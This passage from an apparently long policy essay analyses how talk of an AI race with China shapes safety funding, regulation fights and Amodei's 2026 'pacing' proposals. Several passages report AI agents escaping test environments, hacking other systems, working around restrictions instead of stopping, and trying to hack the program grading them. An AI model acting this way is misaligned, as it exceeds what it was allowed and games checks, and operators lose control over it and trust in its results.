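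This is persuasive as a verdict on that literature but less persuasive as a verdict on the risk, because the database search left out preprints and the technical reports in which companies and government institutes describe what their models do. The search cut-off also came before most of the evidence now in dispute appeared.

### What happened in 2026

Scholars who study promises do not claim that all of them are false. Moore's law, for example, came true. Calling a warning promissory explains how it gathers support, but not whether the event it warns of will happen. By 2026 there was some direct evidence on that question.

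The flaws that Mythos found were real. The makers of OpenBSD and the other systems have repaired the examples that Anthropic described, and the British testers got their results on their own equipment. Britain has a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, announced on the same day as the institute's new name, but the institute published the model's failures as well as its successes.

Evidence of loss of control came from the companies' own tests and included actual incidents, so it was not speculative. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. One of the year's incidents involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published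 in October, described its models taking unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Although frightening stories can be good publicity, that seems unlikely to be the companies' main motive for reporting these incidents themselves, because the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies as a result. A stronger objection is that the incidents are a long way from extinction. Anthropic called the impact of its own cases minimal. The incidents show that agents sometimes act against their operators' wishes and get past barriers meant to hold them. The claim that much more capable agents would do the same on an irreversible scale is still a forecast, and Bareis and colleagues are right to ask how anyone arrives at it.

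The incidents also combine risks that a race story would be expected to favour with risks it would push aside. When an agent escapes a test and breaks into someone else's computers, that is both a cyberattack and a loss of control. The June order covers only part of this. It directs prosecutors to pursue "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer, which describes a criminal using a tool much better than an agent that nobody told to attack. The NSA's secret test measures how well a model can hack, not whether it will do so unasked.

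## Where the money for AI safety comes from and goes

Private donors provide most of the reported spending on AI safety, far more than the government testing bodies in Britain and the United States. The largest donor in 2025 was Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave about $409 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list from a platform that publishes all its grants. The other donors on the list gave about $157 million combined. The list's estimates for 2026 total about $1.85 billion.

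| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical safety research, security, training people for the field |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Defences against biological and cyber threats, model safety, AI's effect on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Grants that it recommends to wealthy donors, and its own AI fund |
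| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, cooperation between AI systems, the welfare of AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100 million | Safety work and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and in Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly reducing the risk of human extinction from AI |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Mostly small grants to researchers and new organisations |

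These totals are rough because some donors on the list also give to one another, so some money appears twice, and because several of the 2026 figures are targets. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from hiring material that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million covers everything it funds, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, one of the companies competing to build AGI, so it can spend more on safety work when OpenAI's value rises.

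Totals for even the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, vary by source. Its public database shows $324 million in 2025 from its main AI fund. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists $351 million for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). Manifund reaches $409 million by adding a second Coefficient fund, for catastrophic risks in general. The growth is very fast on any count. By its own figures, Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

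One of its grants, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is nearly twice what the British government planned to spend on its AI Security Institute in 2025/26.

### What governments pay

Britain's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". Over those four years it planned to raise the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative science, from £220 million a year to £400 million. ARIA also funds some safety research, including a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, so the government spends more on AI safety than the institute's budget.

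In October 2026 ministers announced a further £120 million for the institute as part of a package of AI measures that also paid for cyber defence, biosecurity and investment in British AI companies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The American testing centre, CAISI, is much smaller. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates its funding at about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a government fund for modernising technology. Congress told NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. Counting all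 $55 million as safety spending gives a figure more than five times CAISI's $10 million.

Some federal safety money goes to universities. AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds research on control and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) through one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

### What companies pay

Outsiders know least about the companies' own safety spending, which may well be the largest sum. The leading developers do not publish safety budgets that outsiders can check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

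Even if an AI company published its safety budget, it would be unclear which work should count as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell, so a company could honestly count that work as either safety or product development.

The money that companies give to outside researchers is easier to see. In October 2023 leading developers set up a joint AI Safety Fund of "$10 million+" through their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum. Manifund reports that the fund has announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Companies have lately offered computing instead of cash. Nvidia pledged computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million of credits for their models. The companies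 set the prices behind these figures, and the computing and credits probably cost them a good deal less to provide.

### Data centres and defence

Jason Furman estimates that American spending on data centres is running at about $840 billion a year. The $1.85 billion expected from the donors in 2026 is about 0.22% of that. S&P Global (2026) counted $217.7 billion raised by generative AI firms in the first half of 2026, or about as much every day and a half as the donors are expected to give all year.

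The ratio is a poor measure of whether safety spending is adequate. Money for safety research goes mostly to people, while data centres are expensive regardless of how they are used. A field can also grow only as fast as it finds good researchers. Coefficient's head of AI grantmaking writes that the foundation's main constraint is staff time, which suggests that more money would not immediately produce proportionately more research.

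Defence spending is more closely tied to the race narrative. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more, citing China. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, almost 25 times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

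The timing is consistent with the view that race talk brought in the money, but the armed forces had other reasons to buy AI, and ChatGPT appeared halfway through the period. The later figures are hard to compare. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, a new budget heading that covers drones and ships as well as software.

Federal funding for civilian science similarly favors using AI. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, while overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). One year of that fall would probably affect a university safety researcher more than anything CAISI can offer.

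### A safety share, worked out three ways

The British package of October 2026 is a convenient example for examining what share of AI funding is for safety, because the Treasury itemised it. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the total of the items at £621 million.

| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of £621 million |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Security Institute | £120 million | 19% |
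| The institute and two cyber-defence programmes | £250 million | 40% |
| The institute, cyber defence and biosecurity | £415 million | 67% |

The narrow definition of safety spending covers only the institute, whose staff study whether AI systems themselves are dangerous. The wide definition covers anything that protects people from a threat AI might worsen. Both are defensible, but the wide one gives a figure three and a half times as large. Counting the £200 million of model credits in both the safety money and the total would raise the wide share to 75%.

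Some items are hard to classify as AI safety spending. The £60 million National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend British computers, but it is partly industrial policy, since £25 million of it is a fund for British AI and cybersecurity firms. The biosecurity lab will use AI to spot dangerous pathogens, which would be useful even if nobody ever used AI to make one. Officials had similar trouble in 2006 classifying projects that used nanotechnology to clean up other hazards.

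Either share, wide or narrow, can be compared with another country's only if that country's spending is sorted by the same rule. The British government's earlier AI plan allows a partial comparison. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of the plan's £2 billion was for the institute, which is 12% on the narrow definition.

### Did money follow the race?

If claims of a race affect funding, budgets should change after officials start making them, and money should shift towards threats that involve a rival. The American centre is a fairly clean test, because in June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it and told it to assess foreign competition.

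Congress gave the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024 and the same for 2026, after it had been renamed CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the White House's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, partly to promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The centre would test for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analyse Chinese models. NIST's total budget would fall by 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress add themselves.

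The administration proposed to multiply a testing budget by two and a half while cutting the rest of the agency, and it gave competition as a reason. Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model can't explain the $28 million, because the White House published its budget in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos, and agencies draft their requests many months ahead. General worry about AI hacking could explain it, since models were improving quickly through 2025.

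Congress has been less generous. In June the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to put CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise that to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that House rules cap such bills at a level set by the appropriators, which was $20 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year. According to the committee's record, members also approved by voice vote amendments telling the centre to study interpretability and to assess AI that carries out AI research by itself, both of which bear on loss of control.

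Money for keeping technology away from China has grown faster. Congress raised the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, by 25% to $235 million for 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414 million for 2027 to protect advanced technologies "from foreign adversaries". That is about 20 times the $20 million in the CAISI bill. The bureau is a law-enforcement agency that deals with much more than AI chips, so this comparison overstates the difference, but the direction fits the sorting hypothesis.

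Cybersecurity funding doesn't fit the hypothesis well. The same White House budget would cut about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber-defence body, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). An administration whose first priority was defence against Chinese hackers would be unlikely to cut this agency. The cut probably has more to do with the agency's history with Trump, who fired its first director in 2020 for calling that year's election secure.

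### British grants before and after the new name

In Britain, the grants are more informative than the total budget, which stayed flat after the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Four months earlier, the institute had invited proposals on "systemic" safety, which covered deepfakes and misinformation as well as cyberattacks, with grants of up to £200,000. After the renaming, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with the same limit per grant. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the fund's focus as areas critical to national security, such as misuse and the protection of critical systems.

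Misinformation dropped out between those two calls and security came in, which looks like sorting. The institute has since assembled a much larger fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project, with over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several donors. Research on loss of control has therefore gained more than five times as much as the Challenge Fund offered. Claims about a foreign rival don't obviously explain that increase, and much of the money comes from outside government.

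Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the October 2026 package to earlier security incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Treasury's language is competitive in places, but its worry is about dependence. Ministers wrote that Britain could not risk relying entirely on technology built overseas, and much of the AI that Britain uses is American.

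### The research that lost

Research on bias and misinformation has lost official support in both countries. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants on diversity and misinformation, citing the administration's objections to diversity programmes and to what the administration called censorship, rather than competition with China. Some of what looks like an effect of talk of a technological race is the ordinary result of a change of government, and the two are hard to tell apart from the two budgets alone.

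Labour research did a little better. The British package includes £10 million a year in new money to study how AI will change jobs, though this is small beside the £415 million for security. In Washington, *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from COSSA, an association of social scientists, quotes House appropriators encouraging the National Science Foundation "to support research on AI’s implications on society", but they specified no sum. Politicians in both countries have evidently noticed voters who fear for their jobs, an interest group that foreign rivalry doesn't create.

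Funding for biosecurity has grown almost everywhere. Coefficient, a donor focused on catastrophe, increased its biosecurity giving from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first months of 2026. Biosecurity is also the largest item in the British package, although the British government is focused on hostile threats.

### Fear of a rival as a source of safety money

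Twenty-six organisations wrote to House appropriators in April 2026 to ask for more money for NIST and CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) was signed by the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the safety laboratory FAR.AI, consumer advocates and a software trade association, among others. The signatories described work on interpretability, testing and evaluation as "critically important to maintaining the United States’ edge". Groups worried mainly about dangerous AI were asking for safety money by appealing to the race, much as Maynard once asked for nanotechnology safety money by promising commercial success.

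Using the race to argue for safety funding seems to be a sensible tactic. The administration has proposed only one large increase for official testing, and it justified that increase by the race. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the House science committee that testing models "does require resources", according to FedScoop. DARPA's share in AI Forge has a similar military justification, since commanders can't use a system they can't control. Without a sense of rivalry, the government might have let CAISI close, which was a real possibility in early 2025, when the new administration was cutting staff across government.

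Money won by invoking a technological race comes with conditions. Part of CAISI's $28 million would go towards promoting sales, described as "global adoption of American AI". If an evaluator found a serious fault in an American model, publishing it would help the agency's safety mission but hurt its commercial one. A narrow count of CAISI's safety funding would exclude the promotional part, but nobody outside the agency can say how large that part is.

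Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, RAND and the Washington fellowships are a harder case, because the donor's own concern was catastrophic risk. Fear of a rival created an audience for these experts but accounted for much less of their funding. Some of the money has since gone back into safety research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists CSET among the main supporters behind the more than $30 million that FAR.AI raised in 2025, along with Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A security think tank was thus helping to fund a safety laboratory, so adding up grants from Coefficient and CSET could count the same dollar twice.

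Most of the growth in philanthropy has no visible connection to the race narrative. Coefficient says it is spending more because AI may transform the world within a few years. It cites fast progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, and the companies' revenue growth, along with the hope of preparing the field for new donors. It does not mention China. Astralis funds some cooperation with Chinese researchers, which a donor convinced by the race narrative would be unlikely to do. A race does increase safety funding indirectly, by speeding up the progress that frightens donors, but this effect does not depend on donors believing the race narrative.

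### Why the evidence is mostly correlation

Race talk, model capabilities and private wealth from AI have all grown quickly since 2022, and safety funding has grown with them. There are so few governments and years to compare that almost any of the three could explain the trend. The few cases with useful timing support different explanations. CAISI's larger request came after the race language but before Mythos, while the British increase came after the incidents.

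Better records would help show whether claims of a race change which work gets funded. Researchers could classify every grant by the risk it addresses, applying the same rules to the years before and after a renaming and using coders who do not know the dates. They would also need the rejected proposals, because a funder can change what it supports without changing the wording of its calls, and applicants quickly learn to write "security" where they used to write "safety". If grant titles changed but the work did not, that would support the view that claims of a race mostly change how the work is described.

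Dated drafts of budget requests would be even stronger evidence. If officials settled on $28 million first and added the sentence about dominance afterwards, the race was a selling point, as Japan was for Robert Cooper at DARPA. If an official asked for more testing because a briefing on Chinese models had alarmed someone senior, belief in a race was part of the reason for the request. Historians learned Cooper's motives only because he later talked about them.

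Companies could publish the share of their staff and computing power that they assign to safety, using the same definition each year. Outsiders could then see whether that share falls when a rival releases a strong model.

Congress may soon provide weaker evidence. Its stopgap funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* says funding levels are still unsettled. If lawmakers give CAISI more than $10 million, the figure won't show whether Mythos, the summer's incidents or the race argument persuaded them.

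## How the race argument is used against rules and slowdowns

Safety research costs AI companies little and few of them object to it. Rules can delay a product or expose a company to lawsuits, and people who oppose them often say that the country cannot afford them while it is racing China. The argument has three premises:

1. Rules slow developers down by enough to matter.
2. The rival will not slow down.
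3. A rival's lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

If all three are true, a government should leave its developers alone. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", a plan to win first and deal with the harms later. Abiri adds that the plan also requires a lasting lead, because a lead that disappears within months does not justify accepting permanent risks.

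### What the evidence says about each premise

Rules can slow companies down. Abiri cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and hit small banks hardest. But Abiri argues that well-designed rules do much less harm and sometimes help. Britain's financial regulator lets new firms test products under supervision. Firms in that scheme won authorisation 40% faster than usual and raised 15% more money. The American drug regulator's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.

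This evidence is weaker than Abiri suggests. The British regulator chose which firms to admit, so they may already have been better firms. The drug figures compare one regulated system with another, and much of the improvement came from fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. The figures are good evidence that a well-staffed regulator can work quickly, but they don't show how fast companies would move without one. None of these cases involves AI developers. How much a rule delays them probably depends on the rule, since publishing a safety plan takes a few people's time, while a limit on how fast a company may improve its models slows it by design.

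Whether China would slow down is also less clear than either side claims. Under binding rules in force since 2023, Chinese companies must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and Baidu had to hold back its Ernie Bot for about six months. But officials had dropped a general licence requirement from the draft rules, and most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The rules mainly govern what chatbots say, including whether it respects "core socialist values", and do little to limit how fast a company trains its next model. The claim that Chinese developers work without oversight is therefore false, but the rules are weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown. According to Abiri, Beijing has warned against any international framework that might contain its progress in AI.

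Evidence is hardest to find on whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks that rules reduce. Abiri considers cyberattacks and misinformation in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term, and uncontrollable AI in the long term. In each case, Abiri argues, a country that races without safeguards also arms its rivals, who can steal, copy or download what it builds. This is convincing for hacking and biological weapons, because a stolen model works as well for the thief as for the owner. But Abiri covers the dangers of racing more fully than the consequences of losing, so someone who fears the Chinese government could accept most of the article and still want to be first.

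### What a careful defender could say

The race argument doesn't require a permanent lead, because a few months can be valuable. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, gave American companies a chance to fix their systems before most attackers had anything similar. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government might have had those months instead. A short lead could also grow once AI does most of the research.

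Legislators also write rules for the models they know. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A pause then might have used up the American lead on problems that had not yet arrived. American courts can also hold American companies to a rule, while it is hard to check from outside whether China is keeping a promise.

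These are good reasons to be wary of a long delay by one country alone, but much weaker reasons to oppose a rule that makes companies report accidents or protects employees who raise concerns, because such a rule causes very little delay. Opponents of regulation have seldom made this distinction.

### California's bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model helped cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after pressing for amendments, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

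Opponents talked mostly about harm to start-ups and open-source developers, and about companies leaving California. OpenAI also used the national argument, writing to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and that federal rules should protect "America's AI edge". Wiener replied that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving.

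Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, in a message that did not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spent on the campaign, because California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not how much it spent on each.

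OpenAI's later requests make its preference for federal rules look less principled. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state laws and proposed a voluntary federal framework in exchange, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Google also asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. OpenAI still opposed binding state rules, but its proposed alternative had become weaker, as we would expect if it did not want rules and was using the race argument as cover. A kinder explanation is that OpenAI was adapting to a new president who was unlikely to impose binding rules.

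Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It met much less opposition than SB 1047, probably because it mainly asked companies to disclose what they were doing.

### The attempt to block state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by all fifty states as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters of the moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

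The margin was larger than the actual opposition because Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted with the majority once he knew he had lost. But enough Republicans objected to defeat it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it would not protect children and musicians. Tennessee had recently passed a law against using AI to copy a singer's voice. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

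In November, Trump asked Congress to try again, writing that China would otherwise catch up easily. Republican leaders could not get the measure into the annual defence bill, and on 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order instead. The order again described a race with adversaries for supremacy. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Trump did not ask Congress to override state child-safety laws, which suggests that the White House had learned from the July vote.

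A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, describes the administration's proposal to override state laws without creating a new regulatory body. Congress had not enacted it by July 2026 and was still arguing over the idea in November. New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, in the same month as Trump's order.

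### Money in the elections

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that promised to oppose policies that would slow innovation or let China gain superiority in AI. It reported raising $125 million by the end of the year, more than twelve times what Congress gave CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, for 2026. Meta set aside about $65 million more for state races.

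The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements hardly mentioned AI and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use, though one of Palantir's founders had donated to the group. In the March 2026 Illinois primaries, the group backed two former Democratic members of Congress, Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

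Election results are a poor measure of donors' influence, because donors often back candidates who would have won anyway, and an attack may frighten other legislators even if its target wins. The absence of China from the advertisements may be more informative. It suggests that people who spent tens of millions of dollars to prevent AI rules, and presumably tested their messages, did not think talking about China was the best way to persuade voters. By September 2026, ABC News reported, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from data centres while Trump kept supporting them.

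Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes cancelling state laws without a strong federal replacement. The group also wants tight controls on chip exports, so the rivalry with China featured in both sides' campaigns.

### The week of 12 September

Amodei's views had been changing for some months. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including his company, had concentrated on transparency laws, chip controls and data on jobs because that was all that seemed politically possible. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, and said that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

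Amodei published his September essay four days after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, posted widely read warnings about the speed of AI development. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computers nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

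Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean stopping, and that companies would use the time to study and correct their models.

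Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported a slowdown, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated that he agreed. On 13 September Trump rejected the idea, saying that he wanted to stay ahead of China. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that on 14 September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and called the warnings "a hoax". On social media Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and clever president. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

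David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, said that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. This contradicts Trump, because the same rules cannot both ruin the leading companies and secure their lead. Sacks also told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them. That ignores Amodei's main point, which is that a company that slows down alone falls behind. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which is probably why Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

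Trump's two replies are also hard to reconcile. He called the danger a hoax, but he would need competition with China as a reason for doing nothing only if the danger were at least partly real. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was more consistent. He wanted both guardrails and a lead over China, and called for the industry's leaders to meet and work out the guardrails.

### Xi's visit and the accord

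Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. Although Trump had just cited China as the reason not to slow down, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) wrote on 25 September that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. The agreement shows that the rivalry did not prevent cooperation on safety, but it is only slight evidence that China would agree to slow down, because a hotline does not slow AI development.

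On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

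The accord is close to the first step of Amodei's plan, but no law backs it and it includes no agreement on pace. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions are fair, but Sacks's gives less reason for further action. Within about two weeks, Trump went from calling the warnings a hoax to announcing a safety agreement, but he did not accept any delay.

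### Racing and slowing down at once

Amodei still believes in much of the race argument. In 2023 he told senators that pausing American AI would "hand over its power" to adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep chip exports to China restricted.

Amodei has changed his view of the benefits and drawbacks of a slowdown. In the inequality *r* × *H* > *d* × *V*, he thinks that *r*, the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, has grown, because researchers can now learn a great deal from extra time with models that act on their own. He also thinks that the government can keep *d*, the lost chance of winning, small with export controls and agreements, so speed is not the only way to keep a lead. He has not lowered *V*, the value of winning.

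The claim about *d* is the weakest part of Amodei's case. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and he says that a coordinated plan could do this without giving up the American lead. Yet Raschka put the best Chinese open model only about three months behind the best models on public sale. With that gap, if American companies were delayed by twelve months, Chinese companies would have to be delayed by at least nine for the United States not to fall behind. Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months in hacking skill, which would reduce the necessary Chinese delay to five or six months.

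An American slowdown might also slow Chinese developers somewhat, because they learn from American models and would have less to copy. Tighter chip controls might slow them further, but existing controls have not stopped Chinese companies from staying within months of the leaders. Slowing down for a year and keeping the lead would therefore probably require either an agreement with China or much more effective controls. American companies could delay a month or two for testing without either and still be ahead.

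### Critics on both sides

People who want to win the race thought that Amodei had conceded too much. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan threatens both ways to win, which are owning the open models that everyone else builds on and reaching superintelligence first. Rules that require someone to remain in charge of a model would discourage open release, because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Leavy says that China already leads in open models and that one of them, Qwen, was downloaded three billion times in six months. Download counts include repeated automatic downloads, so the number of users must be much smaller, but open release does conflict with recall. Leavy also assumes that whoever reaches superintelligence first will benefit, which Amodei doubts unless developers first learn to control it.

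Other critics thought Amodei still believed too much in the race. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of stirring up a cold war over AI and noted that he had told CBS News he held "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. This objection matters because the last step of Amodei's plan needs China's cooperation, and China has less reason to cooperate with a country that says its purpose is to stay ahead.

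Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but wrong to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government makes them. Evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its salaries may soon want jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed. This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, though Amodei also asked governments to require other companies to accept them. Karpf's broader claim, that Amodei wants only rules that help Anthropic, fits Amodei's later proposals less well.

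### The second essay, Congress and Britain

In November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blog post of 2 December, quotes him on two disputed points where his position could cost Anthropic money. Amodei holds that any federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that following it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

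Mowshowitz also reports that Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei accordingly supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Mowshowitz agrees with this answer but disputes Anthropic's strategy of staying in front so that its good practices spread to competitors. He argues that the company speeds everyone up by leading, and Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still set an example.

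In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more radical proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in the libertarian magazine Reason. This narrower ban is close to the speed limit that Amodei wants, so his company, which is preparing to sell shares, now agrees with two politicians hostile to the industry on at least one danger.

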